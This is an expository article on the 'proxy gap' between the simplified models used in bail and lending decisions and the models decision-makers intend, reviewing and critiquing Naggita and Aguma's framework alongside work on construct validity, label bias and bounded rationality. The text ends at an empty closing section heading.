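# Proxy models and intended models in decision-making: how the gap between what is measured and what is meant arises

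## What proxy models and intended models are

Judges who set bail and banks that lend money have to predict how strangers will behave. They usually use a simplified model that leaves out some relevant information. It consists of inputs, an outcome and a rule for predicting the outcome from the inputs. In *The Equity Framework* (2023), Keziah Naggita and J. Ceasar Aguma call this the proxy model and contrast it with the intended model, which fits the decision-maker's purpose and the setting in which the decision takes effect. The difference between the two is the proxy gap.

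Their paper belongs to research on fairness in machine learning, in which programs learn rules from past examples. Much of that research examines whether a model's predictions are equally good for different groups. Naggita and Aguma are more concerned with whether the model bases its decisions on the right things, and with what happens to people after it approves them.

### The bail case

Naggita and Aguma's main example comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. Some courts, including those of Dane County in Wisconsin, also consult a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This tool uses the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, past convictions and jail or prison sentences, and past missed hearings. The tool leaves out other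 things that affect whether the defendant turns up in court. Naggita and Aguma list a support system, financial stability, occupation, living conditions and a working phone with internet access.

The tool is narrower than they describe. It produces separate scores for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from a group that promotes the tool, lists only four factors for the missed-hearing score, and age is not among them: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and an older missed hearing. Each factor earns points, and the total converts to a scale from 1 to 6. Each locality draws up its own table linking scores to release conditions, and the judge weighs the result along with other information.

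Surveys of people who have missed court support the view that circumstances outside the criminal record matter. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) reports a national poll in which 37% of those who had missed a court date, or lived with someone who had, gave forgetting as the main reason. Another 18% could not get off work or had other obligations, 8% had no ride and 8% had received no notice. The poll covered civil, family and traffic cases as well as criminal ones. Currin's *Failure to Appear in Court* (2026) summarises, for Dane County, a survey closer to the bail setting. That survey reached 432 people in Kentucky and Utah after their arrest on a warrant for missing court. They too most often said they had forgotten the date or never known it. Transport problems and not understanding the process came next, and 79% gave more than one reason.

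Naggita and Aguma also write that a model with the missing inputs "would have been a better predictor", but they do not test this. The nearest evidence is a San Francisco study of 3,699 supervised-release cases, which Currin also describes. Housing was the most significant predictor of a missed hearing: people in shelters or on the street were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss one as people with stable or transitional housing. But past convictions and recent missed hearings also predicted new missed hearings, so the PSA's short list of inputs is useful for prediction. The defendants in the study had high needs or a raised risk of missing court, and housing may matter more for them than for the average defendant. It remains unclear how much accuracy a court would gain by adding housing or work to the PSA.

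Some tools have used such inputs. An earlier tool, the *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool* (Pretrial Justice Institute, 2013), gives a defendant 5 points for having neither a home phone nor a cell phone, 4 for renting instead of owning and 9 for contributing nothing to the rent or mortgage, out of a maximum of 82. More points mean higher risk. A table of tools from the R Street Institute (2023) lists employment, education and living situation among the input categories for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. Naggita and Aguma's list of missing inputs has also changed. Their 2022 preprint named a support system, financial stability and a "job lineup", but not housing or phones. The list is best read as an illustration of what an intended model might contain.

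The bail example also involves obstacles that keep people from showing a model their true situation or from meeting the terms of its decision. A defendant without a committed lawyer may have nobody to dispute an error in the criminal record. Someone who lives where police patrol heavily is more likely to be arrested. After release, other obstacles may arise, such as a job with no time off or a probation officer with too many cases. Two defendants with the same record may therefore differ in how likely they were to acquire it and how likely they are to get to court.

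### Features, labels and constructs

In machine learning, a feature is an input to the model, such as the number of past missed hearings. A label is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. For the PSA's first score, that outcome is a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. Ground truth is the collection of features and labels that everyone treats as correct when they train or test a model. It can include errors, such as the cases Naggita and Aguma mention in which a parent's charges ended up in a defendant's file.

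Often the thing that matters is what social scientists call a construct, which can't be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. A model builder has to infer these from something observable, such as income for socioeconomic status, changes in pupils' test scores for teacher effectiveness, or a new arrest within two years for reoffending. Each choice rests on assumptions that can hold for some people but not others. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a firm that judges the quality of employees by their past salary, and so carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into its judgement of who is good at the job.

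In that literature, a proxy is usually a single quantity that stands in for another, as salary does for quality. Naggita and Aguma apply the word to a whole model, which can differ from the intended model in its features, in what it predicts and how heavily it weighs each feature, or in the obstacles it takes into account. They define a separate mathematical measure or comparison for each kind of difference. The models can differ even when the label is well chosen, since a court could choose the right outcome to predict but use too few inputs to predict it.

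### Immediate and delayed evaluation

When a program labels a photograph as showing a cat, anyone can look at the photograph and see whether the label is right. Naggita and Aguma call this immediate evaluation. The check uses the same photograph as the prediction, and nothing happens between the two that could change the answer.

A lender cannot check a loan decision in this way, because the application does not reveal whether the borrower will repay. Repayment may depend on whether the borrower later loses a job or falls ill, so the lender has to wait, perhaps for years, to find out. This is called delayed evaluation. It also occurs in bail decisions, because the court learns who appears only after it has released people.

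The gap causes most of its harm when outcomes are delayed. A model builder who has chosen poor inputs for recognising cats sees the errors at once and can try others. A lender finds out late, after circumstances not covered by the application have affected the result, so a borrower can meet every criterion and still default. The lender also sees the default without its cause. The file shows the same income and credit history as at approval, plus the bad outcome, and the natural conclusion is that people with such files are bad risks.

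For example, Naggita and Aguma cite a 2019 analysis of peer-to-peer loans by Jeremy Turiel and Tomaso Aste, in which 15% to 20% of the borrowers whom the model had classified as worthy of a loan later defaulted. This gives an idea of how often approved borrowers fail to repay, but it doesn't measure the proxy gap. Some borrowers would default even under a model that used every relevant fact available at the time of the decision, because nobody could have foreseen the illness or the layoff.

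### Two senses of "intended model"

The paper uses "intended model" in two ways. In the formal definition, it is "the evaluation model that depicts the physical and social environment" in which the decision takes form. In this sense, it is the process in the world that later determines whether the borrower repays or the defendant appears, and so whether the decision was right. Elsewhere, the intended model is something that decision-makers could have used from the start. The paper attributes their failure to use it partly to their difficulty in articulating what they want to measure, which only makes sense if the intended model expresses what they mean. One of its closing questions for decision-makers is which class of evaluation model would be best to use, and this fits only the second sense, because people can choose a tool or a test but not how the world turns out.

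The two senses often coincide. A bank that wants its money back means to measure repayment, and repayment is also the outcome that later settles whether the loan went well. In the bail case, the two can differ. Suppose a judge worries that a defendant will flee the state. The defendant stays in town but forgets a hearing, and the court issues a warrant. The release went well by the judge's standard, because the defendant didn't flee, but the court records a failure to appear.

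Legal scholars have criticized the practice of treating missed court dates as flight. Lauryn Gouldin's *Defining Flight Risk* (2018) separates true flight, in which a defendant leaves the jurisdiction, from "local" nonappearance. It argues that grouping the two together hides differences in how wilful and persistent the behaviour is and how easily a court could prevent it. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) adds that bail tools cannot tell the two apart because the data available to their builders do not distinguish them. The National Center for State Courts' *Missing In Actions* reports that most people who miss court are not trying to evade justice, so most recorded nonappearances are not the flight that a judge fears.

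The choice of sense changes what counts as an improvement. The information about phones, housing and work that Naggita and Aguma want to add would probably help a tool predict missed hearings, and so bring it closer to the process that determines the outcome. But it could also take the tool further from the judge's purpose. Under Colorado's scoring, a defendant who rents, has no phone and pays nothing towards the rent starts with 18 points, yet a person with so little money may be among the least able to flee. If the court reads those points as flight risk, it may detain someone who needed a text message reminder. Naggita and Aguma instead want the added inputs to reveal obstacles so that somebody can remove them, but nothing in the score ensures that a court will use it that way.

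The first sense also applies when evaluation is not delayed. A website can check at once whether a program's verdict on a comment matches a moderator's label. But *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* points out that toxicity is itself a construct, and the moderator's label may not capture what the website means by it. Quick feedback helps only if the label does capture that meaning. Later sections therefore specify which sense they use. The intended model "as purpose" is what the decision-maker means to measure, and the intended model "as outcome" is the process that settles whether the decision was right.

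### The causes that the paper names

Naggita and Aguma write that decision-makers use the proxy "more often than not", and name three main causes, "among others". The first is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power. The second is past experience and a biased view of the world, and the third is difficulty in articulating what one wants to measure.

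Each of the causes the paper names could operate in a bail court. The Colorado manual takes eight of its twelve items from a face-to-face interview and the other four from online criminal justice databases. A busy court saves time by using only the databases. A judge who once released a defendant who then vanished may give too much weight to whatever the next defendant has in common with that one. A court that asks for a measure of "flight risk" may accept a count of missed hearings without noticing that it measures something different. The Pretrial Justice Institute suggests self-interest as a further cause, which the paper does not name, since a tool offered only as a predictor of nonappearance in general can be presented as more successful than one meant to predict flight.

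These illustrations show that the causes are plausible, but they aren't evidence that the causes operate or that one matters more than another. The paper provides no such evidence either. It lists the causes in one sentence of its review of related work, with seven citations: a short entry by Simon on bounded rationality, psychological studies of subjects such as thinking biases and people's reasons for voting, and two works on measures and proxy attributes. It also gives no count to support its claim that decision-makers use proxies "more often than not".

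Naggita and Aguma make a bolder claim about consequences. They argue that decision-makers who do not know about the gap pair the proxy model's features with later real-world outcomes and treat the result as ground truth, so the next model learns from an incomplete record of why people succeeded or failed. They expect this to feed a lasting cycle of inequality. They support the argument with definitions, a short proof and examples, some with invented numbers, and report no experiment.

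## Formal definitions of the gap

Naggita and Aguma measure the proxy gap in three ways. The feature gap compares the two models' inputs, the label gap compares how heavily each model weighs those inputs, and the obstacle gap compares the obstacles people face before and after the decision. Naggita and Aguma give formulas for the feature and label gaps, which a small bail example is enough to test, but describe the obstacle gap only in words.

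### Features and weights

Suppose the intended model uses D features. The feature gap is then a list of D zeros and ones, with this entry for each intended feature i:

ΓX(i) = 0 if some proxy feature is identical to intended feature i, and 1 otherwise.

A list of zeros means there is no feature gap. In Naggita and Aguma's example, a bail model uses criminal history, current crime and age at arrest, while the intended model uses job, support system and financial stability. None of the features match, so the feature gap is (1, 1, 1).

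The label gap has a confusing name, because it doesn't compare recorded outcomes. It compares importance scores, the numbers that show how strongly each feature moves a model's prediction. Write ωT(i) for the score of feature i in the intended model and ωP(j) for the score of the matching proxy feature. Then:

ΓL(i) = ωT(i) − ωP(j) if there is a match and both scores have the same sign, and ωT(i) otherwise.

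Both models have to be of the same type. For example, both could be logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability.

A court might want to predict missed hearings. Its proxy model uses a recent missed hearing, a pending charge and a prior conviction. The intended model uses the first two, plus housing and phone access. The gaps below are calculated with illustrative weights.

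| Intended feature | Intended weight | Proxy weight | Feature gap | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed hearing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Pending charge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Unstable housing | 0.5 | absent | 1 | 0.5 |
| No working phone | 0.4 | absent | 1 | 0.4 |

The feature gap is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the label gap is (−0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The proxy gives too much weight to missed hearings and pending charges, and none to housing and phones. So far, the two measures give a sensible description of what is wrong with the proxy.

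### Where the formulas go wrong

The feature gap counts a feature as missing even when the proxy model includes a close substitute. Colorado's older bail tool gives points for renting instead of owning, which overlaps with unstable housing but isn't the same thing. A court that added this question would still score 1 for housing, the same as a court that asked nothing about housing. Even a substitute that agreed with the real feature in 99 cases out of 100 would count as a complete miss.

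Neither gap counts surplus features, which the proxy model uses but the intended model doesn't. In the example, the proxy also gives some weight to a prior conviction, but the table has no row for it because it isn't on the intended list. If the court added the defendant's neighbourhood to the proxy too, both gaps would stay the same.

That is a serious omission because, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, a surplus feature can make a model worse when the model learns from a proxy label. In their example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, this person is less likely to offend again but more likely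 to be arrested again. A model that learns from arrests will add risk for the neighbourhood, which makes its predictions of offending worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody can observe all offending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and with the same record, and the larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Adding an input can therefore do harm, but we cannot tell from the data whether it does in that county. In health data that did include a measure of need, a model with 128 inputs found more high-need patients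 than one with 150. Adding inputs is safe when the proxy label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

The label gap's rule about signs is a mistake. Suppose both models use age, with a weight of 0.1 in the intended model and −0.4 in the proxy. The weights differ by 0.5, but because their signs differ, the formula drops the proxy weight and returns 0.1, the same value as if the proxy had ignored age. With a proxy weight of +0.4, the formula would return −0.3, so the proxy that gets the direction wrong has the smaller gap in absolute value.

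Leaving a feature out of a model can add less error than giving it the wrong weight. In a linear model with uncorrelated features on a common scale, a wrong weight increases the average squared error by the square of its difference from the correct weight. If the correct weight for age is 0.1, a weight of −0.4 adds 0.25 and a weight of +0.4 adds 0.09, while leaving age out, which is equivalent to a weight of 0, adds 0.01.

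Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose that, among people who are alike on all other features, a feature rises with the proxy label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the model is linear in that feature, it predicts the true outcome better when the feature is left out. Their proof splits the change in squared error from adding the feature into two parts. The first is the extra variation in the predictions, which raises the error. The second depends on how that variation relates to the true outcome, and it lowers the error only if the two move together. When the signs are opposite, they move in opposite directions, so both parts raise the error. The formula gives the same value to leaving a feature out and to using it backwards, although leaving it out is provably better.

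Zero weights also cause problems for the label gap. Zero conventionally has no sign, so a shared feature with a weight of 0 in the intended model and 0.4 in the proxy has a label gap of 0. A court could therefore rely heavily on an irrelevant feature and measure no label gap for it.

A similar error undermines the paper's one formal claim about how the measures relate. Naggita and Aguma state that a feature gap always implies a label gap, but their proof assumes that a missing feature's entry in the label gap, ωT(i), is not zero. Suppose the intended model gives missed hearings a weight of 0.6 and hair colour a weight of 0, and the proxy uses only missed hearings, also with a weight of 0.6. The feature gap is then (0, 1), but the label gap is (0, 0). Removing zero-weight features from the intended model's list before comparing the models fixes this. Naggita and Aguma are right that a label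 gap does not imply a feature gap, since two models can share every feature and weigh them differently.

Even a correct entry in the table can mislead. The proxy gives a recent missed hearing 0.9 instead of 0.6, and some of that excess may come from leaving housing out of the model. People without stable housing miss more hearings, so such a model will attribute part of housing's effect to missed hearings. The entries −0.3 and 0.5 may then largely count the same mistake twice.

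The formulas also leave out the cut-off. Two courts can use models with identical weights and still make very different decisions if one releases people with a predicted risk below 20% and the other releases those below 40%. Naggita and Aguma concede that their label gap may not suit every type of model.

### Obstacles and utilization

To describe obstacles, Naggita and Aguma compare two sets of features for the same person. The first, z, holds the values the person would have without obstacles. The second, x, holds the values the person actually shows. The size of the obstacles is a weighted sum of the differences:

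O(x, z) = α1(z1 − x1) + α2(z2 − x2) + …

The weights α express how strongly barriers hold the person back on each feature. Suppose a defendant's record deserves a score of 6, but a parent's charge in the file lowers it to 5. If α for this feature is 2 and nothing else differs, the obstacle's size, O, is 2. A decision-maker with a budget δ for removing obstacles can reduce it to O − δ, or to zero if δ is at least O. The formula assumes that removing an obstacle never lowers any feature, so each feature must be coded so that higher is better.

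Access obstacles, such as the error in the file, arise before the decision, and utilization obstacles, such as having no ride to court, arise after it. The obstacle gap is the difference between the two kinds, but Naggita and Aguma don't say how to calculate it. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't work, because if the file error and the missing ride each have size 2, the result is zero, even though a lawyer could fix the first and only a bus ticket could fix the second.

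They also write, without proof, that a bigger feature gap means a bigger obstacle gap. This does not always hold either. A court that leaves out age when the intended model includes it has a larger feature gap, but nobody faces a new obstacle as a result.

The paper gives a formula for model utilization, which is meant to show how people fare after the model approves them. If the proxy model approves m people, utilization is the number of them who actually turn out as the approval predicted, divided by m. This is the share of positive predictions that prove correct, known in machine learning as precision. The default rates in the peer-to-peer loan analysis that Naggita and Aguma cite correspond to a utilization between 0.80 and 0.85.

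Precision leaves out everyone the model refuses. Suppose a court releases 100 defendants, of whom 85 appear, and detains 50, of whom 40 would have appeared. Its utilization is 0.85. If it becomes stricter and releases only the 20 safest defendants, of whom 19 appear, its utilization improves to 0.95, but it now detains 106 of the 125 people who would have appeared. This is awkward for a framework meant to help people who face obstacles, since a cautious court would refuse them first.

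Another check in the framework does include refused people, using equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires a model's error rates to be the same for every group. But the check compares decisions with the labels that the proxy model receives, and Naggita and Aguma show that passing it guarantees little. In their example, obstacles lower a person's score from 6 to 5, so the person misses a cut-off of 6, yet the model still counts as having equal outcomes.

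### The intended model has to exist first

Every entry in the label gap requires ωT, the weights of the intended model. Naggita and Aguma assume "a pre-existing intended model" already trained on the right features and labels. A court that had such a model could use it instead of the proxy, which would eliminate the gap.

In the bail and loan examples, no intended model exists as a list of features and weights. If the intended model is defined as an outcome, it is only whether the defendant appears. If it is defined as a purpose, the court would need records of what it means to measure, such as true flight, and bail data generally lack them.

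How far anyone can close this gap depends on the target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as all criminal behaviour, from those that people could measure if not for practical barriers, such as detailed health needs. Measuring the second kind may require more surveillance, which would reduce people's privacy.

If a decision-maker can measure the true outcome for a small sample, the method in *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) is a better tool than the label gap. It combines plentiful data on a proxy outcome with scarce data on the outcome that matters. It assumes that the bias between the two is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features, and estimates that bias directly. When this assumption holds, the method needs exponentially less of the scarce data than common shortcuts such as averaging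 two models. The bias is close to what the label gap is meant to describe, and estimating it doesn't require a finished intended model.

Even when the true outcome can't be observed, a model can be tested for particular failures. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. The test first recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome separately, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the result. It then compares the prediction errors person by person. In data on law students, where the intended outcome was first-year grades, the test established that the model was not simply predicting gender, but couldn't establish the same for race. A failure like this is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. Even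 a model that passes may not be predicting the right outcome, since the test rules out only one wrong target.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured quantities that nobody can observe directly, and they judge a measure by its construct validity, the extent to which it captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and has to be supported with argument and evidence. They distinguish it from reliability, which requires similar inputs to give similar results. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a model based on pupils' test scores rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so something was wrong with the measure.

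"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects. Content validity, the closest to the proxy gap, requires a clear understanding of the construct, as well as substantive and structural validity. Substantive validity means that the measure draws on "those—and only those" observable properties that relate to the construct. It covers the same problems as the feature gap but counts surplus features as faults. Structural validity means that the measure reflects how those properties relate to the construct and to each other. It covers the same problems as the label gap and doesn't require both models to be of the same type.

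The other aspects are ways to gather evidence when the construct itself is hidden:

- Face validity: do the results look plausible?
- Convergent validity: do they agree with other, established measures of the same construct?
- Discriminant validity: do they track a different construct more closely than they should?
- Predictive validity: do they predict related things that the measure doesn't use?
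- Hypothesis validity: do they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the measure?

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* traces consequential validity to the education researcher Samuel Messick, who argued that how people define a measure changes how they use it. None of the seven kinds of validity quantifies the gap, but they are more useful to a court than the label gap because the court can work through them without having an intended model.

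Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply these ideas to prediction tools and sort the problems into attribute misalignment (in the inputs), target misalignment (in the outcome) and population misalignment. Population misalignment has no counterpart among Naggita and Aguma's measures. For example, a lender may build a model on customers in one country and then use it in another. The features and weights stay the same, so neither formula changes, but the model may fit the new borrowers badly. Coston and colleagues add that nearly every prediction tool has some of this problem, because it uses past data to inform decisions about the future.

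### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

The label gap compares weights but does not explain why a recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on that question. In its causal diagram, arrows show what influences what. Y* is the target the decision-maker cares about, and Y is the recorded outcome that stands in for it. X is the information available to the model, Z is information that only the human decision-maker has, and D is the decision. The paper then lists five sources of bias.

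Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the intended outcome Y* and the measured outcome Y, as when a new arrest stands in for a new offence. Purely random error is the mildest kind, since a model can still learn the right relationship on average. Error is worse if one outcome is misrecorded more often than the other, and harder still to handle if it varies with people's features. For example, if a court excuses defendants who phone to explain a missed hearing and issues warrants for the rest, people without phones will have worse records for the same behaviour.

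Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome. A defendant who gets supervision and text reminders may appear in court because of them, but he will be recorded simply as someone who appears. Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some decisions. For example, a defendant must be released before he can appear or fail to appear. Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so that some groups are over- or under-represented in the outcome data. Confounding arises when something outside the model's data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge may have released a defendant because relatives in the courtroom promised to bring him back, and they did.

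Measurement error can affect any prediction, but the other four biases arise only when the decision can influence the outcome. This condition is separate from whether evaluation is immediate or delayed. It may be impossible to check a forecast of a house's sale price until the house sells, but Guerdan and colleagues still treat the price as independent of the forecast, because guessing the price doesn't change it. For bail and loans, evaluation is delayed and the decision also affects the outcome, so all five biases can apply.

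Guerdan and colleagues also split model building into two steps. A measurement model first estimates Y* from the recorded data, and a prediction model then learns to predict that estimate. Ordinary accuracy tests can check only the second step, because held-out data doesn't contain Y*. The simplest measurement model treats Y as if it were Y*, and builders often adopt it without noticing that they have made a choice. Of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, 66 also assumed that the recorded outcome was the target, as well as that humans and the model had the same information and that decisions didn't affect outcomes.

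One way to examine the first step is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from work on child welfare. In it, one imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asks what worries remain. In the bail case, a judge still couldn't tell from perfect predictions of missed hearings who would flee and who would forget the date.

This framework handles outcomes much better than the label gap does, and it explains how the bias gets into the data. It is weaker on inputs. Z can represent missing information such as housing, but the diagram takes X as given, so it does not represent the difference between the record a defendant deserves and the record in the file, which the obstacle formula describes. It also gives no overall measure of how far apart Y* and Y are.

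### Targets that no record can match

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that better records are often not enough to correct a bad label, because the target itself may describe a situation that never happens.

Tal's example is a model from the 1990s meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It predicted deaths well, but a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment kept many of them alive, which probably explains the rule. A hospital that followed the model would have given these patients low priority and withheld the care that had made their risk look low.

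The labels correctly recorded which patients had died, but the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and places it at the top of a chain. It lies between the target variable (the risk of death under equal care) and the intended label (whether the patient actually died). Label bias comes next, between the intended label and the actual label, which is what the dataset contains. Errors in collecting and recording the data come below that. Cleaning the data or choosing a more accurate test fixes only the problems below target specification bias.

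For this reason, Tal treats target specification bias as broader than proxy bias in the usual sense, where the label is a different kind of thing from the target, as when health cost stands in for health need. A better label may fix that kind of proxy bias. In the pneumonia case, the target and the label are both deaths and differ only in the conditions under which the deaths occur. Guerdan and colleagues would class the asthma problem as an intervention effect, so the two accounts overlap here.

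The case also shows why the two senses of "intended model" need separating. A model that predicts actual deaths perfectly matches the intended model as outcome, because those deaths already reflect the intensive care, but it is dangerously wrong when judged against the intended model as purpose. Naggita and Aguma's formal definition uses the outcome sense, so it would miss the problem.

Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. The official second is defined by a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. So physicists estimate how far even their best clocks depart from this ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and extrapolating to zero density. They include the remaining uncertainty when they use those clocks to calibrate others. Tal wants the builders of medical prediction tools to do the same and report accuracy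 against the target, with a margin of error, instead of against the labels.

The comparison has limits, some of which Tal points out. Physicists can change the conditions inside a clock, but doctors cannot withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. Statistical methods can help by estimating what would have happened otherwise, but they depend on assumptions about the setting. Someone also has to decide which conditions to hold equal. Tal's account has no formula for the size of the bias. It also covers only the target, so a model with the right target but poor inputs would still satisfy it.

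The choice of conditions also matters for bail. A court might want to know whether a defendant would appear with no help, or whether they would appear if given a reminder and a bus ticket. A defendant who forgets dates could be a high risk without help but a low risk with it. If the court's records come from years when it sent no reminders, it can use them to estimate only the risk without help.

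## Theories of why a limited decision-maker uses a simpler model

Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed that a person of limited knowledge and ability builds a simplified model of the situation and chooses within it. Classical economics assumes a decision-maker who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people can or do perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. The name "bounded rationality" came two years later, in his book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

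### Stopping at good enough

Simon's main example is someone selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. To set the best minimum price for each day, the seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon's seller instead decides that $15,000 is acceptable, starts by asking for more, watches what people offer and adjusts the minimum until an offer meets it. Simon later called this satisficing.

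A simpler model can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a decision-maker has to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he cut the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

The seller's method simplifies the goal as well as the search. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, although any seller would prefer the second. A court does something similar when it records both forgetting a court date and fleeing as a failure to appear. Limited computing power can therefore change a model's target as well as its inputs.

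Such simplifications lead to systematic errors. A judge who never considers housing makes the same mistake about every homeless defendant. These mistakes do not cancel out over many cases, as they largely would if the judge weighed every relevant fact but was sometimes careless, and so was too harsh about as often as too lenient. Simon thought that discrepancies between the simplified model and reality explain much of how organisations behave.

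In his account, people can also correct a poor standard by raising their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering them when such options are scarce. This correction depends on feedback. The house seller gets feedback with every offer, but a court never learns whether the people it detained would have returned to court, so it can remain satisfied with a poor model for years.

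Simon offered all this as a theory. He based the simplifications on "casual empiricism" and left it to others to measure how often people use them. He also separated the question of how to act rationally within one's limits from the question of how to become capable of something better. A judge with four minutes per case may be using the best model available in that time, and that model may still differ greatly from the intended one.

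### Gabaix's sparsity model

Limited attention does not have to produce a simpler model. In the pure form of economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, people respond to every factor but underreact to all of them by the same proportion, and their choices are partly random. To explain why people ignore some factors entirely, a theory needs a penalty that makes small factors not worth considering, and *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) includes one.

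Suppose the best estimate of some quantity is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is how far factor i is from its average and βᵢ is the correct weight. The decision-maker gives each factor a level of attention mᵢ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and treats its value as mᵢxᵢ. Ignoring a factor therefore means treating it as average. For example, a judge who ignores housing treats every defendant as having average housing.

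Let σ² be the variance of the factor, a measure of how much it differs between cases, and let κ be the cost of full attention. If the factors are uncorrelated, the decision-maker chooses m for each one to minimise:

½(1 − m)²β²σ² + κm

The first term is the expected loss from inattention, and the second is the cost of attention. At the best level, a little more attention would save exactly as much as it costs, so (1 − m)β²σ² = κ. This gives:

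m = 1 − κ/(β²σ²), or 0 if that number is negative.

The decision-maker drops any factor for which β²σ² is no larger than κ. This happens when the factor has a small weight, when it hardly varies between cases, or when attention takes a lot of effort.

Gabaix's basic version uses the same κ for every factor, but the derivation also works if each factor has its own. The example below reuses three weights from the bail example, with every variance set to 1. The court can read missed hearings and pending charges from a database, so κ is 0.09 for each. It has to interview the defendant about housing and check the answer, so κ for housing is 0.30.

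| Factor | Correct weight | β²σ² | Cost κ | Attention m | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed hearing | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Pending charge | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable housing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The court ends up using only one of the three factors. It drops the pending charge because that factor matters little, and it drops housing because the cost of attending to it is high, even though housing is the second most important factor. These simplifications add 0.3125 to the average squared error, and housing accounts for 80% of that. If a question on the arrest form cut the cost of attending to housing to 0.09, the court's attention to housing would be 0.64, and the error from housing would fall from 0.25 to about 0.03.

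The calculation counts only losses that the decision-maker feels, so a simpler model can make sense for the people who use it but not for the people they judge. Suppose wrongly detained defendants bear two-thirds of the harm and the court ignores their share. The benefit of attending to housing then falls from 0.25 to about 0.08, and the court ignores housing even when the effort of considering it is at the lower value of 0.09.

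Gabaix cites some evidence that attention is partial. In a 2009 study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, shoppers reacted to taxes as if their attention, m, were 0.35. For car buyers' attention to fuel prices, one study estimated m at 0.72, while another could not rule out full attention. But he acknowledges that no experiment has established the exact shape of the attention function. The shape matters because if the mental effort of attention rises with the square of m instead of in proportion to it, people pay a little attention to everything and ignore nothing.

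The model also explains only some kinds of proxy gap. Since m lies between 0 and 1, the decision-maker can underweight or omit a factor but cannot overweight it, reverse its sign or give weight to something irrelevant. A tool that overweights missed hearings, or adds points for a neighbourhood that has no effect on behaviour, needs another explanation. One reason for this limit is that Gabaix's decision-maker already has a sense of each factor's importance before choosing which to ignore, whereas a court that has never recorded housing cannot know that housing's weight is 0.5.

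How information is presented can also cause errors. Gabaix gives the example of predicting real wage growth from nominal wage growth and inflation. People who pay too little attention to inflation will overestimate real growth when prices rise, but they won't make this mistake if they see the real figures. Similarly, a judge who sees "three missed hearings" on one page and "forty hearings scheduled" on another may consider only the missed hearings.

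Cognitive limits may produce what looks like prejudice. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models people as simple machines with few memory states and finds that such agents can choose rationally and still show belief polarization, in which people with opposing views move further apart. Naggita and Aguma list bounded rationality and a biased view of the world as separate causes of the gap, but bounded rationality may sometimes produce the biased view.

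### The cost of simplicity

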